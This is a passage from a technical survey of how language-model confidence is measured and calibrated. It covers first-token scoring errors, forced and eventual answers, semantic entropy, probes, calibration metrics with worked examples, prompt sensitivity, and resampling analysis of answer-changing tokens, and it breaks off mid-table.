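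Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, distinguish two ways the first token can fail to show the model's answer. In misalignment, the most likely first token is not an option at all, as in "I believe the answer is A". In misinterpretation, it looks like an option but isn't meant as one, as in "A possible answer could be C". To address this, they start the model's reply with words such as "my answer is:". On MMLU, this raised the share of questions where Llama-3.1-8B's most likely first token was a valid letter from 9.5% to 99.3%. For Phi-4-14B, the share rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%.

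Newer models still have the problem. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, showed models a short note about a passage and a multiple-choice question on the passage. The models had to forecast how many of 100 people would answer correctly after reading only the note, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The multiple-choice question included its own instruction to reply with a letter, and Qwen3 models usually answered it before making the forecast. In one case, Qwen3-4B gave "A" a probability of almost 1 and the five numbers a combined probability of about $5 \times 10^{-12}$. Software that compares only the five numbers rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, so its output looks like an ordinary forecast.

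These forecasts had an AUROC of 0.49, averaged over three Qwen3 models. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen case where the answer based on the note was correct gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case where it was wrong, so 0.5 is chance. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the AUROC to 0.62. Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the options' probabilities before rescaling them, and treating a median total below 0.5 as a warning. They also advise reading the model's unrestricted output and checking that the options start with different tokens. With Phi-3-mini, all five numbers started with the same token, so that token's probability could not distinguish between them.

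High confidence in the first token of a longer response may be unrelated to the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that Gemma4-31B-it gives almost all of its probability to one opening token, but is about equally likely to answer correctly when made to start with any of the 20 most likely tokens. An older base model's accuracy, however, fell from 70% with the most likely opening token to 55% with the twentieth.

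### Scoring a fixed list of answers

Where the possible answers are known in advance, researchers can score each one directly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, write a list of wordings $W_a$ for each answer $a$. They compute the probability of each wording as the next text after the prefix $x$, add up the wordings of each answer, and divide by the total:

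$$\tilde{P}(a \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in W_a} p(s \mid x)}{\sum_{b} \sum_{s \in W_b} p(s \mid x)}.$$

One method for yes-or-no questions measures confidence as the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". A value of 0 means an even split, and a value of 2 means "yes" has a probability of 0.88. The method needs no sampling, only a short calculation for each wording.

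Different wordings of the same answer compete for probability, and pooling the probabilities of a list of wordings partly solves this problem. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), an entry in a contest on detecting false statements about images, pools "True", "true" and "TRUE", with and without a leading space, before comparing them with the equivalent forms of "False". For free-form answers, nobody can list every wording. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* gives a check for this case: unlisted wordings cannot change the winner if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. For example, if the top two answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30, the remaining 0.15 is smaller than the gap of 0.25, so the winner cannot change. Holtzman and colleagues propose a different correction, which divides each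 option's probability by its probability in a general prompt for the same kind of task, so that an option does not lose just because its wording is rare.

The log-ratio between two answers' probabilities depends on how the answers are worded. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Instruct work through simple arithmetic questions and give a verdict on the last line. They scored the same points in each response twice, first using the full last line and then using only the words "yes" and "no". The log-ratios from the two wordings had correlations of at least 0.99, but the favored answer changed at up to 11% of the points, depending on the prompt. Longer wordings also tend to score lower because their probability is a product over more tokens.

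Dividing by the total also hides how unlikely the listed answers were. Probabilities of $9 \times 10^{-12}$ and $1 \times 10^{-12}$ become a confidence of 0.9 for the first answer. If the model is in the middle of its reasoning, the score measures which verdict is more likely if one comes next, although the model may be about to write something else.

### Forcing an answer

Another method interrupts the reasoning and makes the model answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, do this after every sentence of a chain of thought. They cut the text there, add the end-of-reasoning marker and a short lead-in to the answer, and record the model's answer. The original chain is unaffected, and each check adds only a few tokens when answers are short.

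A single forced answer does not give a distribution over possible answers. For four-option questions, *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gets a distribution by applying softmax to the logits of the four letters. For open-ended mathematics, *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) forces an answer 100 times at each sentence and counts the results. Single forced answers are also unstable. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, Datta and colleagues found that about three times per chain of thought, the forced answer changed for at most three sentences and then changed back.

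The way an answer is forced also affects accuracy. *VERS* (2026) waited until a model's forced answer was the same four times in a row, then compared several ways to proceed. Returning the forced answer gave 39.5% accuracy, ending the reasoning but letting the model write its reply normally gave 49.4%, and letting it continue reasoning gave about 53%. The first two methods stop the reasoning at the same point, and one likely reason for the 10-point gap between them is that a normal reply leaves room for more working. *OS-Pruner* (2026) found that some models, when cut off very early, continue reasoning in the answer section, whereas GPT-OSS-20B consistently gave only a final answer.

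### Forced answers and eventual answers

Suppose someone asks a model for 17 × 24. If it has to answer at once, it might assign a probability of 0.3 to the correct answer, 408, and 0.1 to each of seven other numbers. The forced-answer distribution then has an entropy of 2.85 bits. If the model can write out its working first, it will multiply 17 by 20 to get 340, multiply 17 by 4 to get 68, and add them. It might reach 408 in 99 runs out of 100. The eventual-answer distribution from the same prefix therefore gives 408 a probability of 0.99.

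Once the model has written "340 + 68 =", the forced probability of 408 also rises to about 0.99. A plot of forced answers would show confidence climbing from 0.3, while a plot of eventual answers would be nearly flat. Both would be correct, since the first shows when the model can produce the answer without further working and the second shows how predictable its final answer is.

Conversely, a model might say "Sydney" with a probability of 0.9 if forced to name Australia's capital immediately, but usually correct itself to "Canberra" if allowed to reason. So "the model is 90% confident at this point in its reasoning" is ambiguous unless we specify which distribution the number comes from. The forced-answer distribution is relevant for a system that might stop the model and use its current answer, while the eventual-answer distribution is better for predicting what the model will say if uninterrupted.

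*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared the answer a model gives when forced to answer before any reasoning with its most common answer after reasoning. The two matched on 67% of forecasting questions, and on 56% of those from early 2026, so the forced answer would often have been a poor guide to what the model usually says.

Bogdan and colleagues compared the two distributions sentence by sentence, using a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 14 billion parameters on ten hard mathematics problems. Sentences containing calculations changed the forced answers most. When the researchers let the model finish 100 times from each point, sentences containing plans or expressions of doubt had the largest effect. Their explanation is that an earlier plan may make a necessary calculation almost inevitable, but forced answers remain poor until the model writes that calculation.

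Estimating eventual answers takes far more computation. The responses in that study averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. If half the response remains on average, 100 continuations from every sentence come to about 30 million tokens for a single response. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) uses much less computation by cutting each response once, regenerating the rest and checking whether the same answer comes back. Correct answers come back more often than wrong ones, but a single continuation gives a very noisy estimate for any one response.

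### Sampling full responses and grouping them

Sampling several full responses to the original prompt estimates how likely the model is, at the start of a response, to reach each possible final answer. The share of responses that give the most common answer is a simple confidence score, often called consistency. It can be calculated without access to token probabilities.

Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, extends this to answers in free text. Kossen and colleagues describe the procedure in three steps. First, the software samples replies, typically ten. Second, a separate language model checks each reply against the existing groups, using the rule that equivalent replies imply each other. A reply that matches no group starts a new one. Third, the software computes the entropy of the group sizes. If $c_j$ of the $N$ replies are in group $j$, the estimate is

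$$\hat{H} = -\sum_j \frac{c_j}{N} \log_2 \frac{c_j}{N}.$$

Suppose ten replies about Australia's capital look like this:

| Meaning | Replies | Share | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.3 | 0.52 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

The semantic entropy is about 1.3 bits, and the consistency is 0.6. Without grouping by meaning, ten differently worded replies would give an estimate of 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten samples.

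A second version weights replies by their probabilities. It adds up the probabilities of the distinct sampled strings in each group, then rescales the totals to sum to 1. Researchers often replace each string's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) describes this step as heuristic.

Entropy estimated from counts in ten samples tends to be too low, because an answer with a true probability of 5% is missing from ten samples 60% of the time. Ciosek and colleagues start from a range of plausible distributions over meanings and update it with each sample. They also use the fact that a meaning must be at least as probable as all its sampled wordings combined. Their method takes more samples when the estimate is uncertain, and it detected false answers as well as the standard method with 59% as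 many samples.

Some methods sample several responses without measuring disagreement between them. Monte Carlo sequence entropy averages the surprisal of the sampled texts without grouping them. Welch and colleagues point out that it can be low even when the answers differ, as long as each has a high token probability. This can easily happen if the calculation covers only the answer tokens after a chain of thought. If five chains led to 408 and five to 398, all with high probability on the answer tokens, the value would be low, although the answer entropy is 1 bit.

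### Asking the model

A model can also assess its own answer. To measure Kadavath and colleagues' P(True), researchers show the model the question and a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is correct. Welch and colleagues ask for "yes" or "no" and calculate

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

This takes one extra pass through the network. A more elaborate version, which Kossen and colleagues use as a comparison, first shows the model worked examples, each with a question, an answer, several other sampled answers and a label marking the answer right or wrong. That version also requires sampling extra answers.

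P(True) is also vulnerable to first-token errors. Guo and colleagues examined LM-Polygraph, a widely used software library whose prompt labels the two choices "(A) True" and "(B) False". By default, the library scores an answer by the probability that the first token of the reply is "True". Qwen3 models usually began their replies with a letter answering the quoted question on MMLU, and with one of the prompt's own labels on TriviaQA. On MMLU, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most $1.2 \times 10^{-10}$. The library's score had an AUROC of 0.50 on MMLU and 0.47 on TriviaQA for ranking the models' correct answers above their wrong ones.

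Dividing the probability of "True" by the total for "True" and "False" raised these figures to 0.66 and 0.86, even though both words remained extremely unlikely. Rescaling had not fixed the forecasts in the same study. A tiny total probability for the two words is therefore a reason to check the score against known answers, but it does not prove that the score is useless.

Verbalized confidence doesn't use token probabilities, so it works with any chatbot. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) shows the model its answer, asks it to reflect briefly on why the answer might be right or wrong, and then asks for a probability between 0 and 1 that the answer is wrong. The stated number may not match the model's token probabilities.

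Asking a model for a confidence score can also change its answer. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* added a field for the score to its answer form. On questions outside the original subject area, accuracy was 60.4% with the field and 65.4% without it. Asking for the score in a separate step after the answer avoids this, but requires another call to the model.

### Probes on internal activations

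As a network processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are values learned in training, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Running a probe costs almost nothing, but it requires access to the model's internals and a set of labeled examples. What the probe measures depends on the labels.

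To train semantic entropy probes, Kossen and colleagues save the activations from one reply to each training question, then sample ten more replies and compute their semantic entropy. They split the questions into high and low entropy at the threshold that makes the values within each group most alike, and train a linear probe to predict a question's group from the saved activations. Training doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The probe can read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, or at the last token of the reply. It estimates whether the model's answers would vary, but not which answer the model favors.

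Boppana and colleagues trained probes to predict which letter a reasoning model will finally choose. Linear probes that read one token at a time performed near chance on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, probably because few individual tokens encode the answer. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each earlier token, did much better. The training labels are the answers the model eventually gave, so the probes predict those rather than the answers it would give if forced to respond early.

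Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, train probes to detect invented names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet labeled these details in long replies by checking them with web search. The probe scores every token as the model writes, and a detail's score is the highest among its tokens. The labels are expensive and imperfect. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, the labeling system caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

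Probes can also fail when the prompt changes. Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict their yes-or-no log-ratio from activations. On new examples with the same prompt format, the predictions correlated with the true values at 0.93 to 0.96. When they trained on other formats and tested on a reworded prompt, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Training on several formats together worked well, so the activations contained the information, but a probe trained on one format did not reliably find it in another.

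## How calibration is measured, and how the method changes the result

A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, answers scored at 70% are right about 70% of the time. It discriminates well if correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. A score can have either property without the other, and measurements of either can change a lot depending on details such as the prompt used to obtain the token probabilities.

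### The metrics, worked through on ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. The table lists the answers from most to least confident. The last column gives the error rate if a system returned only the answers down to that row.

| Answer | Confidence | Correct? | Error rate down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 0% |
| 2 | 0.92 | yes | 0% |
| 3 | 0.90 | no | 33% |
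| 4 | 0.83 | yes | 25% |
| 5 | 0.75 | yes | 20% |
| 6 | 0.70 | no | 33% |
| 7 | 0.65 | yes | 29% |
| 8 | 0.40 | no | 38% |
| 9 | 0.30 | yes | 33% |
| 10 | 0.20 | no | 40% |

A reliability diagram sorts answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. For a perfectly calibrated score, every point lies on the diagonal. If we sort the ten answers here into three bins, the top four have a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.75. Their point lies below the diagonal, which means the model is overconfident on those answers. The next three have a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.67, and the last three have 0.30 and 0.33.

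The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big| = 0.4 \times 0.15 + 0.3 \times 0.033 + 0.3 \times 0.033 = 0.08.$$

ECE depends on how the answers are grouped. With ten bins of equal width, a common default, the same ten answers have an ECE of 0.30. Most bins contain only one or two answers, and the accuracy of a single answer is always 0 or 1. The problem shrinks with hundreds of answers, but it remains in bins with few answers.

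The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Here it is 0.22, and lower is better. AUROC compares every correct answer with every wrong one. There are 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs, and the correct answer has the higher confidence in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.71.

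The last column of the table traces a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of the column, 0.25, and again lower is better. AURC also depends on the model's accuracy. With four errors in ten answers, even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of 0.11, so a lower AURC may only mean the model made fewer mistakes.

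This score can be compared with the scores from two other sets of confidences for the same answers. The first set gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, the model's overall accuracy. The second halves every confidence in the table and keeps the same three groups for the ECE.

| Score | ECE | Brier | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidences | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
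| Original confidences, halved | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.25 |

The constant score has a perfect ECE but doesn't help in choosing which answers to trust. Halving every score ruins the calibration but leaves the ranking unchanged. The Brier score penalizes both poor calibration and failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability.

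Near-constant scores also occur in practice. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) warns that when a model's confidences fall within a narrow range, ECE mostly reflects the model's accuracy. If that accuracy happens to be close to the confidences, the ECE looks excellent.

A high AUROC can mislead too. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. One of its confidence scores was the probability of a correct answer to each question, so all ten answers to a question got the same score. This score had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. It could identify the hard questions but could not tell a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. That may be enough for deciding which questions to pass to a person, but it is useless for choosing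 among candidate answers.

### Entropy needs a fitted mapping

We can rank answers by their raw entropy. High entropy means doubt, so we reverse the sign before calculating AUROC or AURC. ECE and the Brier score don't make sense for entropy, because a value of 1.3 bits doesn't predict that any particular share of answers will be right. Müller and colleagues left mean and maximum token entropy out of their calibration benchmark for this reason.

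Dividing entropy by its maximum possible value gives a number between 0 and 1, but that number isn't a probability. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, about 6% of the maximum for a vocabulary of 100,000. Subtracting that fraction from 1 gives a "confidence" of 0.94, much higher than the probability of either token.

A usable probability requires a mapping fitted to answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, which for entropy $H$ is

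$$p = \sigma(a - bH),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Isotonic regression instead fits a staircase that never changes direction. For multiple-choice probabilities, a common choice is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one fitted number. ECE then measures the entropy and the mapping together, on questions like those used for the fit.

Platt scaling with a positive $b$ preserves the ranking, so it cannot improve AUROC. Müller and colleagues point out that recalibration cannot restore information that the scores no longer contain. If entropy is unrelated to correctness, the best mapping assigns every answer the overall accuracy, which is again the constant score with a perfect ECE.

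### One answer, three prompts

Researchers disagree about whether token probabilities or verbalized confidence are the better measure. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that the result of this comparison can depend on what text precedes the answer when researchers measure its token probabilities.

They tested five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The questions came from four datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (science), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MMLU, all asked without answer options. This gives 20 combinations of model and dataset, with 734 to 1,155 answers in each. Every model wrote a short guess and the probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang then held the guess, the stated probability and the correctness label fixed. They computed a token score,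 the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, after each of three different texts:

| Text before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message has the question and "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| User's message has the question; reply opens with "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.297 |
| User's message asks for a guess and a probability; reply opens with "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |
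| *Verbalized confidence, for comparison* | | 0.702 | 0.433 |

The model originally wrote the answer after the third text. Verbalized confidence, with an AUROC of 0.702, ranks answers much better than token probabilities computed with the first text (0.568), but worse than those computed with the third (0.757). The token score's AUROC was higher with the third text in all 20 combinations. Since a change of scale cannot affect AUROC, the prompt must have changed the order of the answers.

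Switching from the first text to the third changed which of the two measures had the better AUROC in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only cases where the 95% intervals support a winner with both texts. It also changed which had the better ECE in 8. The switch moved the AUROC difference between the two measures by 0.189 on average, more than the average size of that difference with the first text (0.145).

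The average ECE of the token score hardly changed, but only because increases in some combinations happened to offset decreases in others. With the first text, the mean score was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations, so the models looked underconfident. With the third, it was above the accuracy in all 20, so the same models looked overconfident about the same answers. The model's accuracy largely determined which text gave the better ECE.

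Kim and Kang added the parts of the prompt one at a time to find out which mattered. The largest change came from an instruction to give only a guess, as short as possible and not in a complete sentence. Adding it to the bare question raised the AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722 when replies opened with "Answer:". The request for a probability had little effect on the ranking. When replies opened with "Guess:", it lowered the AUROC by 0.002, though it raised the mean score from 0.663 to 0.732. Each part's exact contribution depends on the order in which the parts are added.

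The first-token problem from the previous section is a likely explanation. Chat models tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so "Canberra" has a low probability as the first word of the reply even if the model has high confidence in that answer. The multiple-choice version of the experiment fits this explanation. Both of its prompts required a letter as the answer, though one also required a probability. Switching between them changed the AUROC difference between the measures by only 0.043 on average, and never changed which measure had the higher AUROC. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, still had large shifts, so the form of the reply may not fully explain the result.

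The effect also appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, where the third text gave a higher AUROC in all 16 combinations. The effect was weaker and had no consistent direction in base models, though many of their replies were excluded because they didn't follow the requested format. None of the experiments had the models reason before answering.

A mapping fitted with one prompt also fails with another. When Kim and Kang fitted isotonic regression to the scores from one prompt and applied it to those from the other, the Brier score, which had been between 0.17 and 0.20, rose by 0.12 to 0.15. An abstention threshold tuned with a test prompt may therefore be badly wrong in a product whose prompt is worded differently.

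The rule for marking answers also affects the result, by an amount that depends on the prompt. The default rule accepts a reply that contains the reference answer or is contained in it. Requiring an exact match lowered accuracy from 0.493 to 0.387 on the three datasets where an exact match was practical. With the first prompt text, this changed the ECE difference between the measures by 0.181, in favor of the token score every time. The drop in accuracy widened the gap for verbalized confidence, which was already too high, and narrowed it for the token score, which was mostly too low. With the third prompt text, both measures were too high and both got worse, so the difference changed by only 0.005. Changing the formula for ECE changed the difference by at most 0.027 on average.

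A subtler mistake is to measure the probability of the reference answer instead of the model's own answer. With the third text, this lowers the mean score from 0.732 to 0.273 but raises the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783. The AUROC looks better because the score uses the correct answer, which nobody has when the system is in use.

Verbalized confidence has similar problems. In another experiment, Kim and Kang inserted an answer after "Guess:" and had the model state only the probability. On TriviaQA, the model gave the dataset's main form of the correct answer 11 percentage points more confidence than the first alternative form on the dataset's list, although both were right. Across all datasets, it gave a correct answer only 5.6 points more than a plausible wrong answer from another model. On TriviaQA, when the correct answer appeared in its alternative form, the model gave the wrong answer 1.9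 points more confidence than the correct one.

### Confidence and the decision to stand by an answer

Every metric so far compares confidence with correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asks whether verbalized confidence predicts what the model will do with its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct.

In the experiment, a model first answers a question. In a separate call, it rates how likely the answer is to be correct, either on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or as a number from 0 to 100. Neither prompt mentions that the model can later withdraw the answer. The model then sees the question and its answer again and chooses between giving the answer to a user and abstaining. Kumaran calculates two AUROCs for each confidence score, one for predicting whether the answer was correct and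 one for predicting whether the model abstained.

Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered, without reasoning first, multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA, which tests knowledge of short facts, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options. For comparison, Kumaran used the probability of the chosen option, after temperature scaling fitted on separate questions.

These log-probability scores predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the ten-step verbal scale. The verbal scores predicted the later decision to abstain better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average over all 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, including four reasoning models. For the log-probabilities, the average difference was close to zero.

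That difference alone doesn't show that verbalized confidence measures something other than correctness. Suppose a model's stated confidence is an imperfect estimate of whether its answer is correct, and the model abstains whenever the estimate is below 0.7. The estimate then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, even if its AUROC for correctness is only 0.65. Any imperfect estimate that determines a decision through a strict cutoff will predict the decision better than it predicts correctness. The gap shrinks if the model applies the cutoff less strictly.

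Kumaran addressed this objection by removing the part of verbalized confidence that a straight-line fit on the log-probability score could predict, then testing what was left. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). If it were extra evidence about the truth, it should have predicted both. In the reverse test, what was left of the log-probability score after removing verbalized confidence still predicted correctness (median AUROC 0.69).

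Some of the agreement between the rating and the decision may also come from their similar prompts, since a prompt can change a score a lot. Both prompts show the model its previous answer and ask it to judge that answer, while the log-probability is measured as the model answers. Measurements inside Gemma 4 support a closer connection between the rating and the decision. A linear probe on the activations just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 but correctness with only 0.66. Kumaran also changed how often the model abstained by pushing its activations along a direction associated with verbalized confidence, after removing what that direction shared with the log-probability score.

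For users, "95% confident" may therefore be a better guide to whether the model will stand by an answer than to whether the answer is true. Verbalized confidence still predicted correctness somewhat better than chance.

### Why answer probabilities saturate after reasoning

The log-probability scores were much less useful in reasoning models. Verbalized confidence predicted correctness better in four of the seven combinations where both were available. Kumaran attributes this to saturation, which means the final answer token has a probability close to 1 almost regardless of whether the answer is right.

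Saturation occurs because the model's uncertainty is about which chain of thought it will write, as in the previous section's example, where some chains lead to 408 and others to 398. Once a chain is complete, the answer token is nearly certain, and its probability no longer includes the chance that the model would have written a chain leading to a different answer.

To avoid this, Kumaran cut the chain of thought at 95% of its length, forced an answer there and read the option probabilities. But on hard questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, Gemini 3 Flash had often not settled on an option by that point, and the AUROC for correctness was about 0.52, close to chance. After the full chain, the AUROC was 0.58, but saturation had risen from about 9% to 71% by Kumaran's measure. Researchers who report a reasoning model's confidence therefore need to say where in the chain they measured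 it.

### Tests with reworded prompts and answers

Xia and colleagues measured how much five confidence measures change when only the prompt wording changes. They tested nine models, from OLMo-2 7B to GPT-4o, on four sets of factual questions. For each question, they varied the wording of either the instruction to answer (ten versions) or the request for a confidence rating (seven versions). "Variation" below is the average standard deviation of the resulting scores. "Sensitivity" is how much more the score differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning, so higher is better. All figures are averages over the nine models.

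| Measure | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Variation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, adjusted for length | 0.280 | 0.287 | 0.729 | 0.084 | 0.194 |
| Sequence probability with Platt scaling | 0.162 | 0.239 | 0.766 | 0.016 | 0.045 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.384 | 0.382 | 0.629 | 0.096 | 0.065 |
| P(True) | 0.256 | 0.276 | 0.774 | 0.061 | 0.229 |
| Separately trained classifier | 0.117 | 0.211 | 0.754 | 0.013 | 0.072 |
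| Random numbers | 0.262 | 0.337 | 0.489 | 0.272 | 0.091 |

The random numbers cannot be used to rank answers, but they had a lower ECE than both verbalized confidence and the unscaled token probabilities. This is because the random numbers average 0.5, while the other two were usually far too high.

Of the real measures, verbalized confidence varied most with the prompt's wording. On one question, GPT-4o's verbalized confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 depending on how the prompt asked for it. Token probabilities varied somewhat less, but all ten instructions told the model to be brief. Kim and Kang's results suggest that a prompt without such an instruction would have changed these probabilities much more.

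Platt scaling squeezed the scores into a narrow range, in some examples between about 0.6 and 0.7, so neither rewording nor changing the answer could move them far. Their sensitivity to a changed answer was lower than that of random numbers. Xia and colleagues therefore recommend looking at stability and sensitivity together, since a constant score would be perfectly stable but couldn't distinguish one answer from another.

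### Tests on long answers

A confidence score for a long answer has to cover hundreds or thousands of tokens. Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 responses from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models on seven sets of science and mathematics questions. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple word problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. The researchers compared verbalized confidence, P(True), claim-conditioned probability (a product of token-level confidences), and answer consistency (the share of ten responses that agree).

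Only answer consistency was well calibrated. Verbalized confidence was one of a few high numbers regardless of the question, and P(True) was close to 1 for many models. The product of the token probabilities shrinks as a response gets longer, so it was close to zero for nearly every long response. Even if each token has a probability of 0.999, the product over 2,403 tokens is about 0.09.

A separate test with up to 20 models measured the probabilities of the letters A to D in multiple-choice questions. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter, which left little variation to separate right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities varied more in some reasoning models, including Qwen3 and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1.

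Two features of the study affect how far the result for consistency generalizes. For multiple-choice questions, the models judged each of the four options separately as correct or incorrect, which is easier than producing the right answer. Because three of the four options are wrong, a model that rejected every option would be consistent and right 75% of the time. Müller and colleagues also summarized calibration by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which gives a bin with a handful of answers the same weight as one with thousands. This correlation can be perfect even if every confidence is twice as high as it should be, so their reliability diagrams are also needed to assess calibration.

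### What a calibration figure must state

Published comparisons often omit what a reader would need to repeat them. Kim and Kang examined 15 comparisons of verbalized and probability-based confidence from 12 studies. Eleven stated the prompt behind the probability-based score, and these were split almost evenly between prompts that asked for confidence (five) and prompts that did not (six). Based on their checklist and the other results above, a calibration figure is interpretable only if it comes with:

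- **The answer and its source.** This includes the prompt and sampling settings that produced the answer, and the exact string that the score and the correctness label refer to.
- **The reading.** For token probabilities, this means the full text before the answer, which tokens count and how they combine. For reasoning models, it also means the point in the chain of thought. For verbalized confidence, it means the exact request and scale.
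- **The marking rule and the accuracy.** An ECE of 0.1 means little without knowing how often the model was right and what counted as right.
- **Any fitted mapping.** The report should name the method, the questions used for fitting and the prompt in which the scores were read.
- **More than one metric.** ECE needs its bins and a reliability diagram with the number of answers in each bin, next to a ranking metric such as AUROC.
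- **The uncertainty of the comparison.** If the figure supports a claim that one measure beats another, it needs an interval for the difference on the same answers.

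## Tokens at which the answer changes

The probability that a model will reach a given answer can stay level for many tokens and then jump at a single one. Researchers look for these jumps with resampling analysis, in which they return to each point in a finished response, let the model continue from there many times, and count how often it reaches each answer. The results also help test the common assumption that the highest-entropy tokens decide the answer.

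### How resampling analysis works

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. It has six steps:

1. The model answers the question once by greedy decoding. This response is the base path.
2. At every position in the base path, the software lists the tokens that had a probability of at least 5% there, up to a maximum of ten.
3. It attaches each listed token to the text before that position and samples 30 continuations.
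4. A second language model extracts the final answer from each continuation.
5. The software combines the answers at each position, weighting each branch by the probability of the token that starts it. This gives an estimate of the eventual-answer distribution.
6. A statistical model searches the resulting series for abrupt changes.

Suppose someone asks a model who the British head of state is, and the response begins "The current year is". The next token is "2021" with probability 0.6 or "2024" with probability 0.4. Queen Elizabeth is the answer in 27 of 30 continuations after "2021" and in 3 of 30 after "2024". The probability of Queen Elizabeth at this position is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If the base path continues with "2021", the probability rises by 0.32 to 0.9 at the next position, so "2021" is a forking token.

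The 5% cut-off limits the analysis to tokens the model might plausibly write, since forcing an unlikely word such as "coconut" into almost any response would send it off course. However, the method therefore misses the rare answer-changing tokens described earlier, which can add up to a large risk over a long response.

To find abrupt changes, the researchers first reduce each distribution to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the response. The statistical model then divides the series into segments, fits a straight line to each, and estimates the probability of at least one break. This method can miss a fork. If a language model starts out evenly split among three answers, certainty in the first answer and certainty in the second are equally far from the start, so a jump from one to the other would not show. The statistical model also tended to find false breaks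 in nearly flat series, and the researchers tuned its noise setting by hand to reduce them.

### Forks in GPT-3.5

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5 on 30 questions from each of seven tasks, using about a million tokens per question. The table shows how many questions had at least one change point, according to the statistical model.

| Task | What the model has to do | Questions with a change point |
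|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Track whether a coin is heads up | 0% |
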